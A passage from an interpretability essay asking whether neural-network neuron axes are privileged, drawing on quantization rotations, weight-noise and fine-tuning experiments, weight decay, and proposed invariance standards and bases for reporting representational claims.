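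QuaRot absorbs its rotations of the residual stream and the attention values into the weights. It can't do this in an MLP's hidden layer, so it adds a Hadamard multiplication just before W_down. It also has to add Hadamard multiplications for the queries and keys because of rotary position encoding. None of this changes the model's output before rounding. After rounding to 4 bits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 8.37, compared with 5.47 at full precision. A better method of rounding the weights lowered this to 6.10.

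SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates instead of rotating them, had a perplexity of 83.12 with the simpler kind of weight rounding. *DFRot* (2024) explains why rescaling helps less. If we divide a large coordinate by 10, we must multiply the weights applied to it by 10, which moves the outlier from the activations to the weights.

These methods also differ in other ways. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *SpinQuant* by applying 100 random rotations to Llama 2 7B, which gave 100 networks with the same function at full precision. After they rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits, average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests differed by up to 13 percentage points between the best and worst rotations. Random Hadamard matrices usually did better, but their accuracy still varied by up to 6 points.

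They then adjusted the rotation to reduce the rounded model's loss on 800 samples of text. The adjusted rotation beat the best of the random rotations. With extra Hadamard multiplications inside the blocks, the 4-bit model averaged 64.0% on the tests, against 66.9% without rounding.

This difference does depend on the axes. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so it gives the residual stream a privileged basis that the stream lacks at full precision. In general, only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs is sure to leave the result alone. (Elhage and colleagues saw almost no change in loss when they rotated a model at ordinary precision, so the effect depends on how coarse the rounding is.)

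But this evidence is awkward for anyone who wants to study the trained coordinates, because they stand out here for being unusually bad for rounding. In many layers of Llama 2 7B, the kurtosis of the activations was above 200, and a random rotation reduced it to about 3, as in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied.

### Noise in the inputs and the weights

Noise on the inputs can't distinguish two networks with the same function, since they give the same output for the noisy input as well. Noise on the weights can. Consider f(x) = w₂w₁x with the input x = 1, and add independent noise with variance s² to each weight. The expected squared change in the output is

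s²(w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴

With s = 0.1, this is about 0.02 for the weights (1, 1) and about 1 for (0.1, 10), though both pairs compute the same function. The curvature at these two pairs differed by a factor of about 50 in the argument over flat minima. Sharpness measures how sensitive a network is to noise in its weights, even if it may be a poor guide to generalization.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for linear networks with two layers. If X is the matrix of training inputs and the noise has suitably scaled variances, the part of the expected loss that differs between solutions is proportional to

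‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

The networks that minimize the sum of all the squared hidden activations and output weights have a *task-specific* geometry, in which the training data alone determine the inner products between hidden vectors. In other networks that fit the same data, the hidden vectors can be arranged far more freely. For example, Braun and colleagues chose weights so that the hidden vectors for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly.

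They also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They started from trained networks with compact, or minimal, representations and expanded them in several ways:

- Rescaling neurons and compensating in the output weights made the networks more sensitive to weight noise.
- Adding neurons with output weights of zero did too. Such a neuron has no effect at first, but if its activation is 10, noise of 0.1 on its output weight changes the output by about 1.
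- Duplicating neurons and halving their output weights did less harm. Two copies average out some of the noise on the incoming weights, although noise now enters through two output weights instead of one.
- Changing the input weights in directions that the training images never use had no effect under weight noise but made the networks sensitive to input noise.

Only the first three results are counterexamples to the premise, because the networks in the last one agreed on the digits but not on every possible input. With almost no noise, all the versions had about the same test error, so ordinary accuracy didn't show the difference.

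#### Why equal noise ignores the axes

Let ε be a noise vector whose entries are independent and have variance s². Its covariance matrix is s²I, and after a rotation R it is

R(s²I)Rᵀ = s²RRᵀ = s²I

If the noise is also Gaussian, its whole distribution stays the same, because the covariance matrix determines the distribution of a Gaussian with mean zero.

The earlier layer has output y = h₁. Noise of variance s² on each unit adds s² to the variance of the output. After the 45-degree rotation, the output is (h′₁ + h′₂)/√2, so each unit's noise contributes s²/2 and the total is again s². Noise on unit 1 alone would add s² before the rotation but only s²/2 after it. Unequal noise could therefore reveal the axes, for example if one unit ran on a faulty part of a chip.

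The same reasoning applies to noise on the weights, even with a ReLU. Suppose we rotate the nonlinearity as well, replacing σ with σ_R, and add Gaussian noise matrices N₁ and N₂ to the rotated weights. The output is

(W₂Rᵀ + N₂) σ_R((RW₁ + N₁)x) = (W₂ + N₂R) σ((W₁ + RᵀN₁)x)

N₂R and RᵀN₁ have the same distributions as N₂ and N₁, so the rotated network is exactly as robust as the original. Braun and colleagues' results are good evidence that networks with the same function can have importantly different geometry, but they are no evidence that the neuron basis is privileged, because even the solutions most robust to weight noise in their linear networks are unique only up to a rotation.

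### Changing the weights on purpose

Adding noise to a network shows how much its output changes, but not whether the change makes sense. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines this using small networks that take a pixel's position and return its color, so a single picture shows a network's output for every input it can receive.

A network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring, draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were effectively identical. When they changed individual weights in the evolved network, one weight opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink, but changing a weight in the trained network just distorted the picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*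 describes such pairs as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

Sweeping one weight at a time depends on the axes, so it could miss the same orderly structure in the trained network if that structure lies in rotated coordinates. To test this, Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights along random directions. Again, only the evolved network produced meaningful variations of the skull. Random directions don't favor the stored coordinates, so the difference between the networks can't be due only to the choice of basis. However, the variations were judged meaningful or not by eye, and the detailed comparisons cover only three images.

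### Further training

If small changes to the weights have different effects in two networks, training them further probably will too. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this first on the function |x|. They built one network by hand from the identity

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and trained others to fit the same function. They then trained each network toward a slope of 0.25 and back to 1, over and over, using only positive inputs, and measured the damage on negative inputs. In the hand-built network, a weight after the sum controls the slope on both sides, so training on one side can move both sides together and bring both back.

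After 20 cycles, the hand-built networks had forgotten much less, as long as the slope changed in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth wave, which has no such symmetry, they lost the advantage and forgot more.

Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained them on part of an image, for instance to open the skull's mouth and close it again. The two kinds of network differ in size and architecture as well as organization, so a control that adds neurons to the Picbreeder networks is more informative. Lehman and Stanley gave the added neurons outgoing weights near zero, which left the picture unchanged, and found that the networks forgot more as the number of added neurons grew.

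In another experiment, they trained new networks to draw the same images while also matching the distances between activation vectors in a Picbreeder network. Rotation preserves those distances, so matching them copies the geometry of the activations but not its alignment with individual neurons. The new networks forgot less than ordinary trained networks but more than the Picbreeder originals. Geometry therefore accounts for at least part of the Picbreeder networks' advantage. The rest could come from the axes or from imperfect copying of the geometry.

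#### What the optimizer adds

Geometry can also make gradient descent train two equivalent networks at different speeds. In f(x) = w₂w₁x, a small gradient step changes the output at x = 1 in proportion to w₁² + w₂², so with the same step size the output changes about 50 times as fast with weights (0.1, 10) as with (1, 1). Rotating a hidden layer that can absorb the rotation doesn't change the training speed, because gradient descent is equivariant under such rotations.

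Adam isn't equivariant under rotation, as Singh's rotated twins showed, and this also affects fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix and trains only a small correction BA. Rotating B to BQ and A to QᵀA leaves the correction unchanged. B starts at zero, so two rotated twins begin with no correction and compute the same function.

As in the earlier two-weight example, Adam generally moves the two corrections in different directions, while gradient descent moves both in the same direction.

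Singh found this split at the first update on both modular addition and text. With SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon, the twins differed at that step only by rounding error. But the practical effect was small. On text, the held-out losses of the twins trained with Adam differed by at most 0.0008, and averaging their corrections raised the loss by less than 0.00001.

These rotations were inside the adapter. By the same algebra, rotating a model's residual stream, as QuaRot does, should also change the path it follows during full fine-tuning with Adam. We can't tell from the outputs of the original and rotated models before fine-tuning how far apart they will end up.

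### Choosing the smallest weights

Training may also favor some equivalent networks over others, since weight decay pushes toward small weights. Theiss and colleagues had shown that adding, duplicating and scaling neurons can drastically change the similarities between inputs in a ReLU layer. They then asked when choosing the smallest weights would leave only one possible set of similarities. For a network with one hidden layer, they minimize

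‖W‖² + ‖b‖² + ‖A‖²

where W holds the incoming weights, b the biases and A the output weights.

Suppose a neuron's incoming weights and bias form a vector of length p, and its output weights form a vector of length r. The neuron's effect on the output depends on the product pr, while the sum of its squared parameters is p² + r². For a fixed product, this sum is smallest when p = r, so minimizing it fixes each neuron's scale. A neuron whose output weights are all zero adds to the sum without affecting the output, so the minimum excludes it. Copies of a neuron can remain, but at the minimum they don't affect the inner products between activation vectors.

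The side of its boundary on which each neuron fires can still vary. Theiss and colleagues prove that the inner products are nevertheless unique under three conditions:

- Neurons at the essential boundaries can produce the whole function within the available width, without any of them working against others at the same boundary.
- The nonlinearity has a linear part, as ReLU does, since ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.
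- The linear terms that the different boundaries contribute are linearly independent, so reversing some neurons can't compensate for reversing others.

Each boundary then contributes to the inner products in proportion to its total effect on the output. Six two-neuron networks that solve XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) satisfy the conditions. For each network's function, the minimum gives the same inner products at any layer width.

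The earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), fails the third condition. Its linear terms lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the last is the sum of the other two. We can therefore reverse all three neurons without changing the function or the minimum cost. But at the input (1, 1), the reversal changes the squared length of the activation vector from 2 to about 2.83.

Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights, just as it doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise, and Singh points out that weight decay commutes with rotation for this reason. Penalizing this sum can therefore determine a layer's geometry but can't make its neuron axes privileged. In a ReLU network, the nonlinearity does that. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would be different because rotation changes that sum.

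The theorem describes the minimum, but weight decay doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Robustness to weight noise is another reason to expect a solution close to it. In a linear network, this robustness favors small activations and small output weights, and Theiss and colleagues also analyze it for nonlinear networks.

### What the function alone can support

Someone who holds the premise can accept all these results. After rounding, the 100 rotated copies of Llama 2 no longer compute the same function, so the premise doesn't require a claim about one rounded copy to hold for the others. The response to noise is a property of the network and the noise together, and the result of fine-tuning is a property of the network, the optimizer and the new data together.

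The version of the premise that Karasan defends allows for this, because it exempts statistics interpreted as properties of one chosen coordinate system. An outlier coordinate can therefore be evidence that a particular set of weights will lose accuracy when quantized to 4 bits, but not evidence about what the full-precision model computes, since a rotated copy computes the same thing without the outlier.

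This is a fair reply, but it makes the premise much weaker. Interpretability researchers often want to predict what will happen when someone edits a model, compresses it or trains it further, and the input-output function isn't enough to predict that. For such claims, networks should count as equivalent only if they also respond the same way to the change being made. Under Gaussian noise or gradient descent, networks that differ only by a rotation the layer can absorb still count as equivalent. Under 4-bit rounding or Adam they generally don't, so the stored coordinates are relevant, though only to predictions about rounding or training with Adam. Researchers would still need evidence about French to show that one of those coordinates represents it.

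## How much invariance should be asked of which claim?

A claim about what a model does with a French question needs a different kind of support from a claim about how it will behave after 4-bit rounding. People in this dispute appeal, often without saying so, to one of four standards:

- **Function standard:** a claim must hold for anything that computes the same function, whatever its architecture.
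- **Architecture standard:** a claim must hold under every change of basis that the given architecture can absorb at that layer.
- **Control standard:** a claim may name a basis if it is covariant and a rotated control shows that the basis is special.
- **Weights standard:** a claim may describe one trained set of weights if it says so.

### What a system computes and how it does so

Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One keeps a running total, and the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. "The program keeps a running total" is true of only one of them, so it fails the function standard, as does almost anything else we could say about how either program works.

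The neuroscientist David Marr separated these questions in 1982. As *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* explains, Marr's computational level describes the task a system performs. The algorithmic level describes its representations, such as decimal or binary numbers, and the steps that transform them. The implementation level describes how a physical device implements both. The function standard allows only claims about the task, but most interpretability research is about the algorithm.

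The function standard suits claims about behavior. "The model answers French questions in French" stays true under any rewrite of the network that preserves its outputs. But as a general rule, the standard would exclude most claims about mechanism, including claims about directions and angles that supporters of rotation invariance want to keep.

Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not of size (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015), so neurons don't belong to the implementation level just because they are small parts of a network. A better test is whether the system's operations depend on the notation. Adding a zero to the end of a number multiplies it by ten in decimal but by two in binary, so the choice of notation affects which procedures are easy. ReLU depends on the basis in much the same way, because it acts on each coordinate separately, so the basis of an MLP's hidden layer belongs to the algorithm.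 The forward pass has no comparable operation on single coordinates of the residual stream, at least once the normalization gains are absorbed into the weights.

### What the architecture leaves open

The architecture standard takes these operations as given. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* likewise gives a system's functional architecture a special role at the algorithmic level.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this question precise by breaking a claim into four parts: the changes of basis to ignore, a mathematical object such as a direction or subspace, the procedure that finds the object, and a statement about it. When the basis changes, the procedure must return the correspondingly transformed object, and the statement must stay true. Researchers can choose to ignore more changes than the architecture allows, but not fewer.

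This rule is appealing because it doesn't depend on which coordinates someone finds convenient. If a number differs between two networks with the same architecture and the same function, neither the architecture nor the function determines it.

The rule also has practical consequences. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some of an attention head's stored keys, based on the cosine similarities between them. But a head's key space can be stretched unevenly and its weights adjusted to compensate, which changes those similarities without changing the output. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two equivalent versions of a model. They dispute that these similarities explain what the original model computes, not that KeyDiff works.

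One objection to the architecture standard is that it does not account for the optimizer. It treats the residual stream's coordinates after training as arbitrary, even if every training run with Adam makes some of them unusual.

The standard also depends on which inputs count. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider two ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same training inputs. On those inputs,

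ReLU(z₁ + z₂) = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

so the next matrix can undo a change that mixes the two neurons. This isn't a symmetry in the strict sense, because the outputs may change on an input that activates only one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact matches to be common in real models. But if two neurons almost always fire together, a claim about the pair is safer than a claim about either one.

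### When a claim names a basis

The control standard allows findings that the architecture doesn't guarantee, as long as a measurement supports them. Covariance alone excludes very little, because anyone can replace "neuron 812 detects French" with "the direction that is now axis 812 detects French", which stays true after a rotation, so the evidence that the axis matters has to come from the control.

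A fair control must also repeat the search that produced the finding. Suppose a researcher checks 14,000 neurons, picks the best French detector, and compares it with one random direction. The neuron has an advantage because it was selected from 14,000 candidates. The researcher should instead rotate the whole layer and compare the neuron with the best French detector among the 14,000 new coordinates, preferably for several rotations.

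Even then, beating random axes is a low bar, as de Varda and colleagues showed by fitting better axes for the residual stream. A control also covers only the property it measures, so a test of kurtosis provides no evidence about meaning.

### When a claim describes one set of weights

The weights standard allows claims about the particular weights that people deploy, compress and edit. Yao and colleagues accept these as claims about the weights together with the procedure that produced them.

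Someone could report an accident of notation as a discovery. "Neuron 41 has large negative activations on French text" may be true of one SwiGLU network, but the neuron's number and the sign of its activations are both arbitrary. Adding "in this checkpoint" makes the sentence accurate, but the reader still can't tell which parts are arbitrary.

Reparameterizing a network tests whether a property depends on notation, and retraining it from new random seeds tests whether the property depends on chance. Yao and colleagues ask for evidence across seeds and training runs before anyone generalizes a geometric finding. A property can fail the first test and pass the second. For example, rotating the residual stream removes its outlier coordinates, but models trained with Adam keep developing them, usually on different coordinates each time. It is therefore reasonable to claim that training with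 Adam tends to produce outlier coordinates, but the claim that coordinate 357 is an outlier should be limited to the model in which it was found.

### The same four claims under each standard

| Claim | Function | Architecture | Control | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An MLP neuron responds to one concept | Fails | Passes, without the neuron's number | Passes if neurons beat rotated axes | Passes |
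| A residual-stream coordinate is an outlier | Fails | Fails | Passes for size, not meaning | Passes |
| Two residual-stream directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 | Fails | Passes | Passes, since it names no basis | Passes |
| Ablating a direction has a certain effect | Fails | Passes if the direction moves with the network | Passes, but calling the direction special requires a comparison with others | Passes |

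The first row assumes an elementwise nonlinearity such as GELU and a fixed set of neurons. Spare neurons would allow further rewritings, including some that reverse the conditions under which a neuron fires. The second row assumes that nearby weights can absorb the normalization gains. If the gains must keep their stored form, as when moving an adapter between copies of a model, the outlier usually survives every permitted change except reordering and a change of sign.

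The claim about cosine similarity is invariant because the residual stream permits only rotations, which preserve cosine similarity. The same claim about two keys in an attention head would not be invariant. Yao and colleagues also warn against assuming that directions at different layers are comparable just because they have the same number of entries. Within the residual stream, the same rotation applies at every layer, so the cosine similarity between directions at two layers is at least well defined.

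An ablation fails the function standard because it changes the network, and two networks with the same function can respond differently to the same ablation. It also matters what "direction" means. Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues took the difference between two average activation vectors. Its length affected the result when they added it to the activations, but only the line it lies on mattered when they removed the activations' component along it. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

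Joshi and colleagues suggest matching the standard to the task. Knowing the representation up to an affine map is enough to classify activations into two groups. They suggest knowing which subspace holds the concept to steer a model, and knowing the individual elements to edit its knowledge. These separate standards are more useful than one rule for all of interpretability, though they leave open which of these conditions are enough in practice.

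### Calculating a basis from the network

If the neurons aren't the right axes, one alternative is to calculate better ones. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed the Interaction Basis, which uses two matrices for each layer:

G = average of hhᵀ

M = average of JᵀJ

Here J is the Jacobian of the network's final output with respect to the activation vector h. G measures how far the activations extend in each direction, and M measures how strongly each direction affects the output. The method has three steps:

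1. Rotate and stretch the coordinates until G is the identity matrix, dropping any directions the activations don't use.
2. Rotate them again until M is diagonal, which leaves G unchanged.
3. Drop directions that don't affect the output, and rescale the others according to their effect.

Suppose we first replace h with Rh, where R is any invertible matrix. Step 1 removes every effect of R except a rotation or reflection, and step 2 removes that. The final coordinates are the same up to sign if M has no repeated eigenvalues after step 1.

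The French and German neurons show why that condition matters. If the activation vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally common, G is 2I. Suppose the layer has no biases and the network outputs both activations unchanged. M is then I, and every perpendicular pair of axes meets the method's requirements equally well. If the network instead doubles the French activation in its output, M has diagonal entries 4 and 1, and the method recovers the two neurons. Minimizing the sum of absolute values would find the neurons in both cases because it uses the sparsity of the activations. G and M contain only averages of squares and products, which may not reflect that sparsity.

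In an MLP's hidden layer, the Interaction Basis is also more invariant than the architecture requires, because it does not distinguish the axes along which the nonlinearity acts from other directions. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and its derivation treats activations and gradients as independent and is done separately for each layer.

#### How the Interaction Basis performed

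In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that uses each layer's effect on the next layer rather than its effect on the final output. They compared it with principal components, mainly by counting how many connections between features a network needed to keep its performance.

The new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, but fewer across the MLP in only three. Its features weren't clearly more likely to track a single frequency, the natural unit of these networks' algorithm.

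It did better on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, where it needed fewer connections at every layer and with every seed. It also found a direction at each layer that separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone distinguished them almost as well as the whole network did (AUROC 0.932, against 0.946). Setting it to the average value for the correct group raised accuracy across the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network used it.

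The method was much less useful for language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the others the team examined were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form doesn't suit large language models. Superposition may be one reason, since the method can't give a layer more features than it has dimensions. The team also didn't compare the new basis with the neuron basis, so the experiments don't show which is better.

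### Choosing an inner product instead

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues allow more features than dimensions. They measure angles with an "atomic inner product", which *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) had already defined.

One argument against relying on ordinary angles between features is that they depend on an arbitrary choice, because one can replace h with Ah, for any invertible A, and have the rest of the network undo the change. This argument doesn't require the existing weights to absorb A, so it relies on something close to the function standard. It is too strong for a residual stream that permits only rotations, since rotations preserve angles.

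Let the columns of D be the features, which Hu and colleagues call atoms. They look for an inner product that makes the atoms perpendicular and equally long, and up to a constant they get

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v

A change of basis turns D into AD, and the matrices cancel:

(Au)ᵀ(ADDᵀAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v

The new angles therefore stay the same under any invertible change of basis, as long as the atoms are transformed too. But we need to know the atoms to calculate the angles. Suppose we choose (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are ordinarily 45 degrees apart. Then (DDᵀ)⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and their new inner product is 0. The same calculation would make any two independent directions in a plane perpendicular, so perpendicularity can't show that we chose the right ones.

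With more atoms than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so Hu and colleagues assume that only a few are active at a time. If every atom has length 1 and at most K are active, the combination is unique whenever all the cosine similarities between atoms are smaller in size than

1/(2K − 1)

For K = 10, this limit is about 0.05. The three features at 120-degree angles have similarities of −0.5, so they meet the condition only for K = 1.

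Hu and colleagues use this condition to score how distinguishable a set of atoms is. Neurons scored poorly, while features from existing SAEs generally scored better but reconstructed the activations less accurately. A new type of SAE, which ignores positive and negative values below learned thresholds, did well on both measures. Across 40 combinations of model, dataset and SAE, more distinguishable features tended to have clearer meanings (a rank correlation of 0.71).

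The low score for neurons is weaker evidence against them than it seems. If we take the coordinate axes as the atoms, D is the identity matrix and the formula makes them perpendicular. They can score badly only if the inner product comes from something other than these axes, so the result depends on that choice. Hu and colleagues also use "neuron" for any coordinate of a representation, including those that don't come right after an elementwise nonlinearity.

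*Invariant Atoms* (2026), a related paper, uses "invariant" in another sense, to describe directions that stay stable when the input changes but keeps its meaning. A direction could pass that test and still depend on the network's coordinates.

### What to report

Yao and colleagues want papers to say where they measured a representation, how they extracted the object they describe, and what they claim about it, though not necessarily in the language of group theory. Combined with a rotated control, this gives a short procedure:

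1. **Name the site.** "Layer 12" isn't enough, because the residual stream, the MLP's hidden layer and an attention head's keys permit different changes of basis.
2. **State its symmetry group.** Say whether normalization gains can be absorbed, then check the whole analysis. For example, a difference between average activations is covariant under any affine map, but comparing it with another direction by cosine similarity is safe only under rotations and uniform rescaling. Using its length as a fixed scale rules out rescaling too.
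3. **Report the control.** For a claim about coordinates, repeat the measurement and any search in randomly rotated axes. For a claim that one direction has a special effect, ablate other directions as well.
4. **State the level of the claim.** Say whether it concerns the function, the architecture's equivalent networks, a basis that passed a control, or one set of weights. A claim about a training method also needs results from several seeds.

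A report on a French neuron might read: "In the GELU layer of block 12, the best neuron separated French from other languages more accurately than the best coordinate in each of 100 random rotations. We tested one trained model." Readers can tell that the neuron's axis matters, that its number doesn't, and that another training run might not produce a similar neuron.
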